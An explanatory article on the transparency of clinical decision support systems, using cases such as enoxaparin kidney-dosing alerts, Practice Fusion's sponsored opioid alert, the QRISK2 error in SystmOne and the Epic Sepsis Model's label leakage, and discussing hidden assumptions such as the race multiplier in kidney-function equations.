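# Transparency of knowledge, behaviour and assumptions in clinical decision support systems

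## What is there to see inside a clinical decision support system?

A clinical decision support system is software that combines medical knowledge with data about a patient to advise a clinician. The advice may be a warning about a prescription, a risk score, a list of possible diagnoses or a proposed treatment. Regulators define the category more precisely. The first computerised systems date from the 1970s. They were slow, had little connection to other hospital software and often stayed within universities. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) recounts that they already raised the question of who is at fault when a doctor acts on advice that nobody can fully explain. Later systems often run inside the electronic health record or the software for ordering drugs and tests, where clinicians can receive advice they have not asked for.

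Judging a clinical decision support system's advice requires looking at the system's knowledge, behaviour and assumptions. Knowledge is the medical content the system relies on, whether people wrote it as rules, took it from guidelines or derived it by fitting a model to data. Behaviour is what the system outputs for given inputs, including when it outputs nothing. An assumption is something the system treats as true without having established it for the particular patient. Many are default assumptions, which the system keeps until it receives evidence against them. For example, it may assume that an unmeasured value is normal.

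### Common forms

Wright and colleagues sorted the decision support tools in health records into 53 types, a taxonomy that *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* adopts. The forms that come up most often are these:

- An alert is a message that appears when an order or a test result meets some condition. Drug safety warnings, for instance about harmful combinations, are among the most widespread kinds of decision support, according to Sutton and colleagues.
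- An order set is a prepared bundle of orders for a common situation. *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist* gives the example of a set for the recovery unit after surgery, in which someone has chosen the drugs and safe dose ranges in advance.
- A risk score turns several measurements into one number, such as the probability that a patient will deteriorate. Its value depends partly on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20%, about 20 in 100 go on to have the event. A score can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance by doubling everyone's risk.
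- A diagnostic program proposes a differential diagnosis, which is the list of diseases still in play, often with a probability beside each. A new finding should reorder the list or strike something off it. In 2020 Sutton and colleagues judged that these programs had had less influence than other forms, partly because doctors had to type in the findings by hand.
- A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary prose. Ask Eolas, the subject of *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)* (2026), helps prescribers choose antimicrobial drugs and cites clinical guidelines in its answers.

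Clinical decision support systems take different forms but have a good deal in common. *Behind the screens* (Fraccaro, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) describes four parts: a trigger that starts the system, the input data, the intervention it computes, and the choices it offers the clinician. Some systems run only on request, others start automatically and issue warnings, and a few act without a clinician, such as software that adjusts a ventilator.

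### One alert, from patient data to advice

Enoxaparin is an injected drug that prevents and treats blood clots. The kidneys clear much of it, so a normal dose builds up in a patient with failing kidneys and can cause bleeding. In an imagined case, a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has a clot in a leg vein. Her doctor orders the standard treatment dose of 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, or 60 mg twice a day.

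The order is the trigger. The system fetches her age, sex, weight and latest creatinine, a waste product of muscle that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Hers is 1.5 mg/dL. It then estimates her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which MDCalc, a collection of medical calculators, gives as:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 if female ÷ (72 × creatinine)

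For this patient, the result is 62 × 60 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.5), or about 29 mL/min. A rule compares this with a limit of 30. Because 29 is lower, the system displays a message proposing 60 mg once a day. The doctor can accept this dose, choose another or override the advice.

The limit and the lower dose are an item of knowledge. They come from the drug's US label. *Enoxaparin*, a 2015 dosing chart from CMS (the federal agency that runs Medicare), summarises the label's instruction to give 1 mg per kilogram once daily, instead of every 12 hours, below 30 mL/min. Anyone with the label can check whether the rule matches it.

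The message is part of the system's behaviour, and so is its absence. If the patient's creatinine had been 1.4, her clearance would have been 31, and the system would have correctly followed its rule and shown no message. The label text on NDCList's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection* recommends no dose change for clearances between 30 and 50 mL/min, but also recommends observing these patients carefully for bleeding. A rule that contains only the cut-off at 30 leaves out the advice about bleeding, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

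The assumption is harder to spot. The equation is valid only if creatinine is steady, and in a sudden kidney injury it keeps climbing for days after the kidneys have begun to fail. Kwong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The value of kinetic glomerular filtration rate estimation on medication dosing*, tested a correction that takes account of the rate of change:

corrected clearance = (baseline creatinine × baseline clearance ÷ mean of the last two creatinines) × (1 − rise over 24 hours ÷ largest possible daily rise)

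The largest possible daily rise in creatinine would occur if the kidneys stopped working altogether. It equals the body's daily creatinine production divided by its total water, estimated at 0.6 litres per kilogram of body weight. Suppose a patient's creatinine was stable at 0.8 mg/dL until yesterday and is 1.4 mg/dL this morning. Her baseline clearance was 55 mL/min and her largest possible rise is about 1.76 mg/dL a day, so the corrected estimate of her clearance is 26 mL/min. The ordinary equation still gives 31 mL/min, so the alert does not fire, even though she should get half the daily dose according to the corrected estimate.

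Kwong and colleagues applied both calculations to 946 critically ill trial participants over a week. The two results put 33.5% of those with acute kidney injury, and 3.8% of the rest, in different dosing categories on at least one day. The assumption is therefore usually harmless, but it fails more often in patients with acute kidney injury, whom a doctor could often recognise if the screen showed the creatinine trend. Two physicians interviewed for *Hospital physicians’ reasoning and information needs* (2026) pointed out that kidney-dosing alerts use the absolute creatinine value when the change might be more appropriate.

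*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) describes a kidney alert system used in the clinics of two Boston teaching hospitals. Its knowledge base of about 356 drugs came from literature reviews and a panel that included a kidney specialist, a pharmacist and a general internist. When a patient's clearance was under 50 mL/min, the software changed the list of doses, the default dose or the default frequency, and a link marked "see details" displayed the estimated clearance. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts in three years. The researchers reviewed 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4% clinically appropriate.

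### Transparency, explanation, faithfulness and auditability

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out a system's knowledge, behaviour and assumptions. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, guidance that the US regulator wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, defines it with a slightly different emphasis, as the degree to which appropriate information "is clearly communicated to relevant audiences". A developer may regard a long manual on a customer website as communication, but a doctor on a night shift will probably not find the enoxaparin limit in it. The alert is transparent to her if she can find the limit, its source, the equation and the date of the creatinine result from where she is working.

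An explanation is narrower, covering only why the system gave a particular output. An example is "estimated clearance 29 mL/min, below the limit of 30". The "see details" link in Boston provided part of an explanation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and a sensible explanation can lack it. Suppose a hospital replaces the Cockcroft-Gault equation with a newer estimate of kidney function. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* points readers to guidance on this change. If the programmers update the calculation but forget to update the alert's message, the alert will cite a creatinine clearance that the software no longer computes. Its stated reason will be false, even though the text is medically reasonable and the advice may be right.

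Auditability means that someone other than the user can later reconstruct and check how the system produced its advice. Auditing the enoxaparin alert requires a stored copy of the weight and creatinine used, the version of the rule, the wording on the screen and the doctor's response. It also requires provenance, the recorded origin and processing history of each item, such as which laboratory sample was used and whether a nurse weighed the patient or copied an old figure. The Boston reviewers found no clearance value in the record for some overrides, so they had to use a different estimate of kidney function. They also found that prescribers who gave "other" as their reason had typed nothing further.

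A system can have one of these properties and lack the next. A hospital might publish its whole dosing table on the intranet but log only that "a renal alert" appeared. Every prescriber could then read the rules, but after a serious bleed no investigator could establish which rule had fired or what patient weight it had used. Another system might keep a complete log but show prescribers only a lower default dose. An auditor could then reconstruct everything, while the prescriber would not notice that software had intervened. Explaining each alert does not make the whole system transparent either. The Boston developers had switched off the category of mild kidney impairment for outpatients to reduce unimportant alerts. That choice may well have been right, but prescribers cannot learn about the missing alerts from a link that is attached only to the alerts they see.

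### Where the knowledge sits

In a rule-based system, people have written the medical logic as explicit rules, and a pharmacist who can open the file can check them line by line. *OntoPharma*, a paper on a prescribing system of this type, explains how its rules handle particular cases. The kidney check uses the most recent result when there are several, and it ignores drugs prescribed "as needed". The paper's example of adding up doses combines 1,000 mg of acetaminophen every eight hours by injection with 500 mg every eight hours by mouth, and gives the total as 3,500 mg a day. The correct total is 4,500 mg, and a reader can catch the error because the rule is visible.

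Written rules still contain choices that their sources do not settle. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026) reviewed Polish product labels for one class of blood pressure drugs. Creatinine clearance governed the dose in 190 of them, but only three specified the Cockcroft-Gault equation and none gave instructions on adjusting body weight. Whoever turns such a label into a rule has to choose which equation and weight to use. In a worked example from *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026), one obese patient's clearance is 55 or 77 mL/min depending on which weight goes into the equation.

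A learned model gets its input-output relation from data. Sutton and colleagues follow common usage in calling such systems "non-knowledge-based". The term is a little misleading, because a model that predicts bleeding has medical content even though it has no written rules. In a simple risk model, that content is in a few coefficients. If the coefficient for age in a logistic regression were 0.03 per year, a statistician could readily see that the odds of bleeding rise by about 3% with each year of age. Whether 0.03 is right for a particular hospital's patients depends on the data behind it. A neural network spreads the same kind of content over many connections, and Fraccaro and colleagues list the resulting "black box" among the disadvantages of neural networks.

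Human judgement enters learned models too, mostly before fitting starts. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) gives the example of an oxygen saturation of zero, which usually means that the sensor has slipped off the finger. Someone must decide how to handle such readings and missing ones, and those decisions affect the finished model but are not visible in it.

Many products mix the two approaches. The cognitive test in *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (2026) derives its scores from about 2,000 features of a patient's drawing and speech, then uses a set of rules to turn the scores into recommendations. The clinician sees a green, yellow or red result, the patient's clock drawings and a recording of the memory task, but not the 2,000 features. She can check the step from scores to recommendations and judge the drawings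 and recording for herself, but she cannot check how the scores were derived.

A language model's knowledge sits in billions of numerical weights fitted to very large amounts of text, with no row for enoxaparin. A hospital can test the model's behaviour by asking about the drug in many different ways and recording the answers, but neither the hospital nor the developer can print out what the model contains about kidney dosing and proofread it. Assistants such as Ask Eolas partly get round this by retrieving and citing guideline passages, which any pharmacist can read. However, the citation alone does not show whether the answer is faithful, meaning that the model based it on the cited passage rather than producing it from the weights and attaching a citation.

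### Who needs to see what

The audiences in FDA's guidance include device users, patients treated with the device, and others who make decisions about it, such as administrators and governing bodies. These groups have mostly different questions about the same enoxaparin alert.

A regulator asks what the product is for, what evidence supports it and for which patients it might fail. Much of what the guidance recommends disclosing helps answer these questions, including the characteristics of the training and test data, poorly represented populations and known failure modes, but none of this information is about an individual patient.

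To see how the alert performs locally across thousands of orders, a hospital safety team needs logs, version histories and a list of what the hospital has switched off. Data from many orders can reveal patterns that no single prescriber could notice. For example, Cho and colleagues found that 40 of the 584 prescribers who received kidney alerts had triggered almost half of them, and had overridden 90.5% of those.

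The patient wants to know why her dose changed, whether software had a part in it and whether her doctor checked it, and an equation is unlikely to help her much with these questions.

A clinician has perhaps a few seconds to check whether the advice fits this patient today, which can depend on whether the creatinine is from this morning or last month, and whether it is rising. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* describes Swiss antibiotic software designed to meet this need by showing every option for a given infection, along with the rule that governs the choice, and leaving the doctor to decide.

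What the clinician can see matters more because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. If someone has entered the patient's weight as 50 kg instead of 60, the alert will fire at a creatinine of 1.4, and a doctor who follows it will undertreat a clot. If her creatinine is rising and no alert appears, a doctor who assumes the dose is therefore safe will overdose her.

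*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found, in an experiment with simulated prescribing, that correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to show an alert it should have shown, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no decision support. Automation bias also appears with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong answers from a model swayed physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

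## What goes wrong when clinicians cannot see what a system knows or assumes?

In several documented failures, clinicians relied on advice they could not check. In some cases they could not see who had chosen the medical content. In others they could not see that a rule had stopped working, or how the developers had defined the disease the software was meant to detect. Most of the faults lasted for years, and the clinicians using the software were rarely the ones who found them.

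### Hidden knowledge: Practice Fusion and Watson for Oncology

Practice Fusion gave tens of thousands of clinicians a free electronic health record. Drug companies provided part of its income by paying it to create alerts inside the record. In the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted that it had designed one of these alerts to increase opioid sales. The statement identifies the buyer only as "Pharma Co. X", but in a separate charging document the department accused Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, of paying kickbacks for the alert.

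Practice Fusion and the manufacturer first discussed a tool that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse. They dropped it and chose an alert about pain instead, for which the manufacturer agreed to pay almost $1 million. Practice Fusion had estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The manufacturer's marketing staff proposed changes to the draft, and at their request Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours, to the list of treatments. The Practice Fusion medical officer who approved the change had no experience of prescribing them.

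The alert went live in July 2016. It prompted doctors to record a pain score, complete a pain questionnaire, and then choose a follow-up plan from a menu. The menu presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Four months earlier, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did start an opioid, to choose an immediate-release one. Staff at both companies had read this guideline while building the alert, but left out its recommendations.

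Practice Fusion's alert fired more than 230 million times before the company withdrew it in spring 2019. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison does not establish how much the alert contributed, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would also see it more often. The public learned of the company's deal with a drugmaker only through a federal investigation (*In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in a settlement that also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts (*Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, US Department of Justice).

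A doctor could read the whole menu and find nothing false in it. One who knew the CDC guideline well might have noticed that the menu conflicted with it, but had no particular reason to check. Naming the sponsor in the alert would have given them a reason. US rules published in 2012 already required certified record software to let users look up who had funded such an alert, but a doctor who suspected nothing was unlikely to do so. Citing a source beside each treatment would also have helped, because the companies took most of the menu from a journal article that was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain, and then added opioids themselves.

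Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained IBM's Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments. In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the previous year. According to these, the training relied largely on invented cases instead of real patients' records. There were 635 such cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and the recommendations for each type of cancer reflected the views of a few doctors. The presentations also mentioned "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the system proposed bevacizumab, which can cause serious bleeding, for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that this was a test case and not a real patient.

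Watson displayed published studies beside its recommendations, so an oncologist in another country could easily think that the studies had determined the ranking. If she had known that the ranking largely reflected the preferences of a few New York specialists, she could have treated it as a second opinion from one hospital and asked whether those specialists had the same drugs and kinds of patients as she did. Agyei (2026) uses Watson and other cases in *Beyond the algorithm* to argue that often nobody in particular is responsible for checking and correcting clinical AI.

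### Hidden behaviour: alerts that stop and scores that are wrong

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid, so the health record at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking it. In 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone, but nobody updated the rule that triggered the reminder. The reminder then appeared only for patients whose records still contained the old code, and it gradually became rarer as new prescriptions used the new one.

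ThinkReliability's *EHR Alert Failure* records that staff noticed and fixed the fault in February 2013. It came to light by chance, when the thyroid-test reminder failed to appear while the informatics researcher Adam Wright was demonstrating the software. For over three years, the screen had looked the same to doctors whether a patient's test was up to date or the rule had failed to recognise the drug. Doctors could have seen the difference if the record had shown when the reminder last ran for a patient and which drugs it had found. Few would have looked, though, and a hospital team that tracks how often each alert fires is much more likely to catch such a fault.

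Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this malfunction and three others at the hospital in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The others also arose from routine maintenance or programming, such as a changed laboratory code or an accidental edit to a rule. The researchers concluded that alerts which fail to fire are especially hard to detect. They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, 27 of whom reported malfunctions at their own institutions. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% of respondents blamed an upgrade of the record software, 62% a change in underlying codes or data fields, and 41% someone accidentally switching a rule on or off. The survey is too small to show how often alerts fail, but it shows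 that the Boston hospital was not unusual.

By 2018, Wright and other researchers had collected 68 alert malfunctions from 14 US sites. These were most often discovered through user reports. That probably skews the collection towards alerts that fire when they should not, because doctors have nothing to report when an alert never appears.

Some faults come from details that few prescribers would think about. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine that involved the route by which a patient takes a drug. Often a rule's list of routes included some that deliver little of the drug to the bloodstream. An eye drop could then set off a warning meant for tablets, or count as treatment that the patient was not really receiving. The problem has persisted with newer software. In 2025 Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues,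 in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, were still developing a method for finding faulty alerts in a large health system.

A wrong number can be as hard to notice as a missing alert. QRISK2 is a British equation that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Family doctors (GPs) use it when deciding whether to offer statins, and many ran it in SystmOne, a records system made by TPP. In April 2016 TPP found that SystmOne was matching some codes in patients' records to the wrong inputs of the equation. A letter to GPs, published by the magazine Pulse, warned that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and devices, said that some scores could have been too high and others too low, and that the overall risk to patients was low. TPP estimated that 260,000 to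 270,000 patients were affected, about 100 at each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*.

The equation was sound. GPs got the right score if they cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, or if they used the public website. The error arose only when SystmOne filled in the form from the record or calculated scores for many patients at once. If the software had listed the diagnoses it had found and the record entry behind each, a GP who knew the patient might have noticed that one was missing. That would have helped during a consultation, but not when a practice was searching its whole list for high-risk patients, because nobody was looking at individual forms.

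### Hidden assumptions: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Patients do better with early treatment, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of health records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items of patient data and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It used data such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and drugs, including antibiotics.

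Epic also had to decide which past patients to count as having had sepsis and when it began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. This assumes that clinicians recognise sepsis when it begins. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as not having had it, and a score that rose just as a doctor was acting on her own suspicion could count as a successful prediction.

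Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. It used a definition of sepsis closer to the official US definitions and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model also identified 183 patients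 with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more patients than the 67%. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so the objection does not explain the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63. The definition of sepsis explains the gap better. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

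The company also maintained that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that clinicians could hover over the score to see which parameters it took into account, and that details of the model's development were available to organisations using Epic. A clinician who hovered might learn that an antibiotic order had raised the score. That explanation could be accurate and still omit the most important assumption, which was that the developers had used such orders to mark the beginning of sepsis.

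Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how a model's AUROC changes with the timing of the scores included. Across 77,582 hospital stays, it was 0.87 with every score up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed all scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The researchers call the problem label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the inputs. Some of the fall could also be because the model has less data early in a stay. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so a model that mostly follows clinicians' orders would often tell them what they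 already suspected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which draws on company documents, reports that Epic made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and began to recommend training it on each hospital's own data. Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

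*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems while the old one ran silently in the background. The new version did better at every site and kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. The pooled figure for the first version in the table below comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

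| Version | Source | Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epic's own figures | Before onset as Epic defined it | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Wong, Otles and colleagues | Before sepsis, without scores after a clinician intervened | 0.63 |
| First | Kamran and colleagues | Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| First | Patel and colleagues | Pooled from three studies | 0.65 |
| First | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before sepsis, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
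| Second | Epic's own figures | Internal validation at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before sepsis, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |

False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. The evaluation still leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because the researchers' definition of sepsis requires clinicians to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still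 used the original.

### Is evidence that a system works enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that clinicians should not refuse advice from a system just because they cannot see how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. London thinks this is justified because good studies show that the drugs help. Plausible mechanisms, by contrast, have often misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, expecting to prevent sudden death, until a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. London concludes that developers should have to show that a system is accurate for a specific use, and that hospitals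 should keep to that use. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it could lead to avoidable deaths.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar position through a different argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They doubt that transparency can justify trust. If a second algorithm explains the first, someone has to justify trusting the second, and no human can follow every step of either. They propose relying on a system when there is good evidence that its process usually gives correct results. This evidence can come from formal testing, checks that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output, the system's record in earlier use, and expert knowledge. They think a doctor still has to judge whether to act on a reliable result when treating a patient.

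The Epic model offers some support for this view. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis warnings in its emergency department. Patients whose clinicians could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients receiving usual care. Evidently, a model can rank patients poorly at one hospital and still be useful at another where staff have a good procedure for responding to it, which inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed.

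Researchers in Michigan also exposed the model's weakness through validation. They could do this without examining its internals, but they had to know what Epic had counted as sepsis and when timing began. Someone who validated the model with every score up to discharge would have got 0.87 and recommended buying it. Studies of Watson had a similar problem. Many measured how often it agreed with local cancer specialists, but agreement between doctors and a system trained by other doctors does not show that patients live longer. A trial that followed patients and measured survival as well as agreement could have tested this.

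Validation before launch would not have caught the amiodarone fault, because the reminder worked when the hospital installed it. The comparison with drugs fails here because an alert, unlike an aspirin tablet, can stop working after a change that nobody thinks of as medical, such as a hospital renumbering its drug list. Researchers could also have validated the QRISK2 equation repeatedly without learning that SystmOne was giving it the wrong inputs. TPP could have found the error by entering test patients in SystmOne and comparing the scores with those from the public website. London could reasonably answer that this is validation too, as long as hospitals test the installed system and repeat the test after every change.

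His answer works less well for Practice Fusion, whose alert made no prediction that anyone could score for accuracy. The companies judged the alert by what one internal message called "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, and reported success in a presentation. The same presentation showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment compared. Patients with the worst pain may have received the strongest drugs, so the figure is weak evidence against the drugs. But validation protects patients only if the people who choose the measure of success want what patients want, and here the programme continued for more than two years despite a poor result on an outcome that matters to patients.

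Somebody also has to do the testing. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Without that testing, a clinician has no evidence that the system is reliable, and London's argument gives her no reason to trust it.

Clinicians and investigators in these cases lacked the name of a sponsor, the origin of the training cases, the list of inputs or the definition of a disease. The missing information was seldom an explanation of how the system worked, which London thinks medicine can do without. A developer can disclose the four items above without making a model simpler or less accurate. Much of this information is more useful to a hospital's safety team or an outside researcher than to a doctor in the middle of a consultation.

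Some of this information belongs at the bedside, even when a model has performed well in validation. The second version of Epic's model gives unreliable scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if there is no blood count yet. On the developer's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these scores, which also excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each health system. A nurse who sees a low score for a newly arrived patient needs to know that the blood count is missing, because she cannot work that out from an AUROC.

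## Which assumptions sit inside a recommendation?

A clinical recommendation can contain six main kinds of assumption: which past patients the patient resembles, what the predicted outcome stands for, what treatment the patient will receive, what a missing value means, how current the data are, and how to weigh harms against benefits. A mistake in any of them can reverse the advice without producing an error message.

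### Which patients this one resembles

Suppose a program flags patients who may have a disease. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90 of every 100 healthy patients unflagged. The developers test it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients there, it flags 160 of the 200 with the disease and 80 of the 800 without it. So 160 of the 240 flagged patients, or 67%, have the disease.

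A family practice then installs the same program, but only 2% of its patients have the disease. Among 1,000 of them, the program flags 16 of the 20 with the disease and 98 of the 980 without it, so a flag is right 16 times out of 114, or 14% of the time. A doctor who still expects 67% of flags to be right will overreact to most of them. The absence of a flag is more reassuring in the practice, where fewer than 0.5% of unflagged patients have the disease, compared with about 5% in the clinic.

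Doctors can do the same calculation with odds, as Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) explain in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. The doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by a likelihood ratio, which for a flag here is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1 in the clinic, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49 in the practice. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but they may differ because patients in a family practice often have earlier and milder disease.

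Risk models contain an assumption about how common the outcome is. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. It contains a constant that makes the average prediction match the death rate among the patients in its data, 10.86%. If a hospital's death rate is much lower for reasons the model does not measure, the model's predictions there will be too high. The data also included very few people over 95, and the researchers suspect that the fall in risk the model shows after age 100 is not real.

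### Race and the kidney-function equation

Some equations explicitly put the patient in a group. Laboratories use creatinine, age and sex to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. The widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data used to develop it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Using this multiplier meant assuming that the average difference applied to every patient recorded as Black.

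In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. If a Black patient's other data gave 18, the equation raised the result to 21, and she could not start until her kidneys got worse. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to one person's biology. Defenders of the multiplier replied that it made Black patients' estimates more accurate on average. Without it, they argued, doctors might give some Black patients too little of a drug or wrongly reject them as kidney donors.

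In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race. Its developers had refitted the whole equation, because deleting the race multiplier from the old one would have made estimates for Black patients much too low. In their test data, the old equation's estimates were typically about 4 mL/min too high for Black patients and nearly right for others. The new equation's estimates were typically about 4 too low for Black patients and 4 too high for others. Accuracy therefore did not settle the debate, which was partly about which errors do more harm and who should bear them. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

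Other specialties have made similar changes. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should not consider race when interpreting lung function tests. It also warns that algorithms can worsen disparities even when they do not use race.

### What the predicted outcome stands for

Developers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they train the model to predict something easier to record. US health systems use software to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used example at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted each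 patient's medical costs for the following year.

Using cost in this way assumes that equally sick patients cost the same. At this hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination. Because of this cost difference, Black patients received lower scores than equally sick White patients, although the algorithm did not use race as an input.

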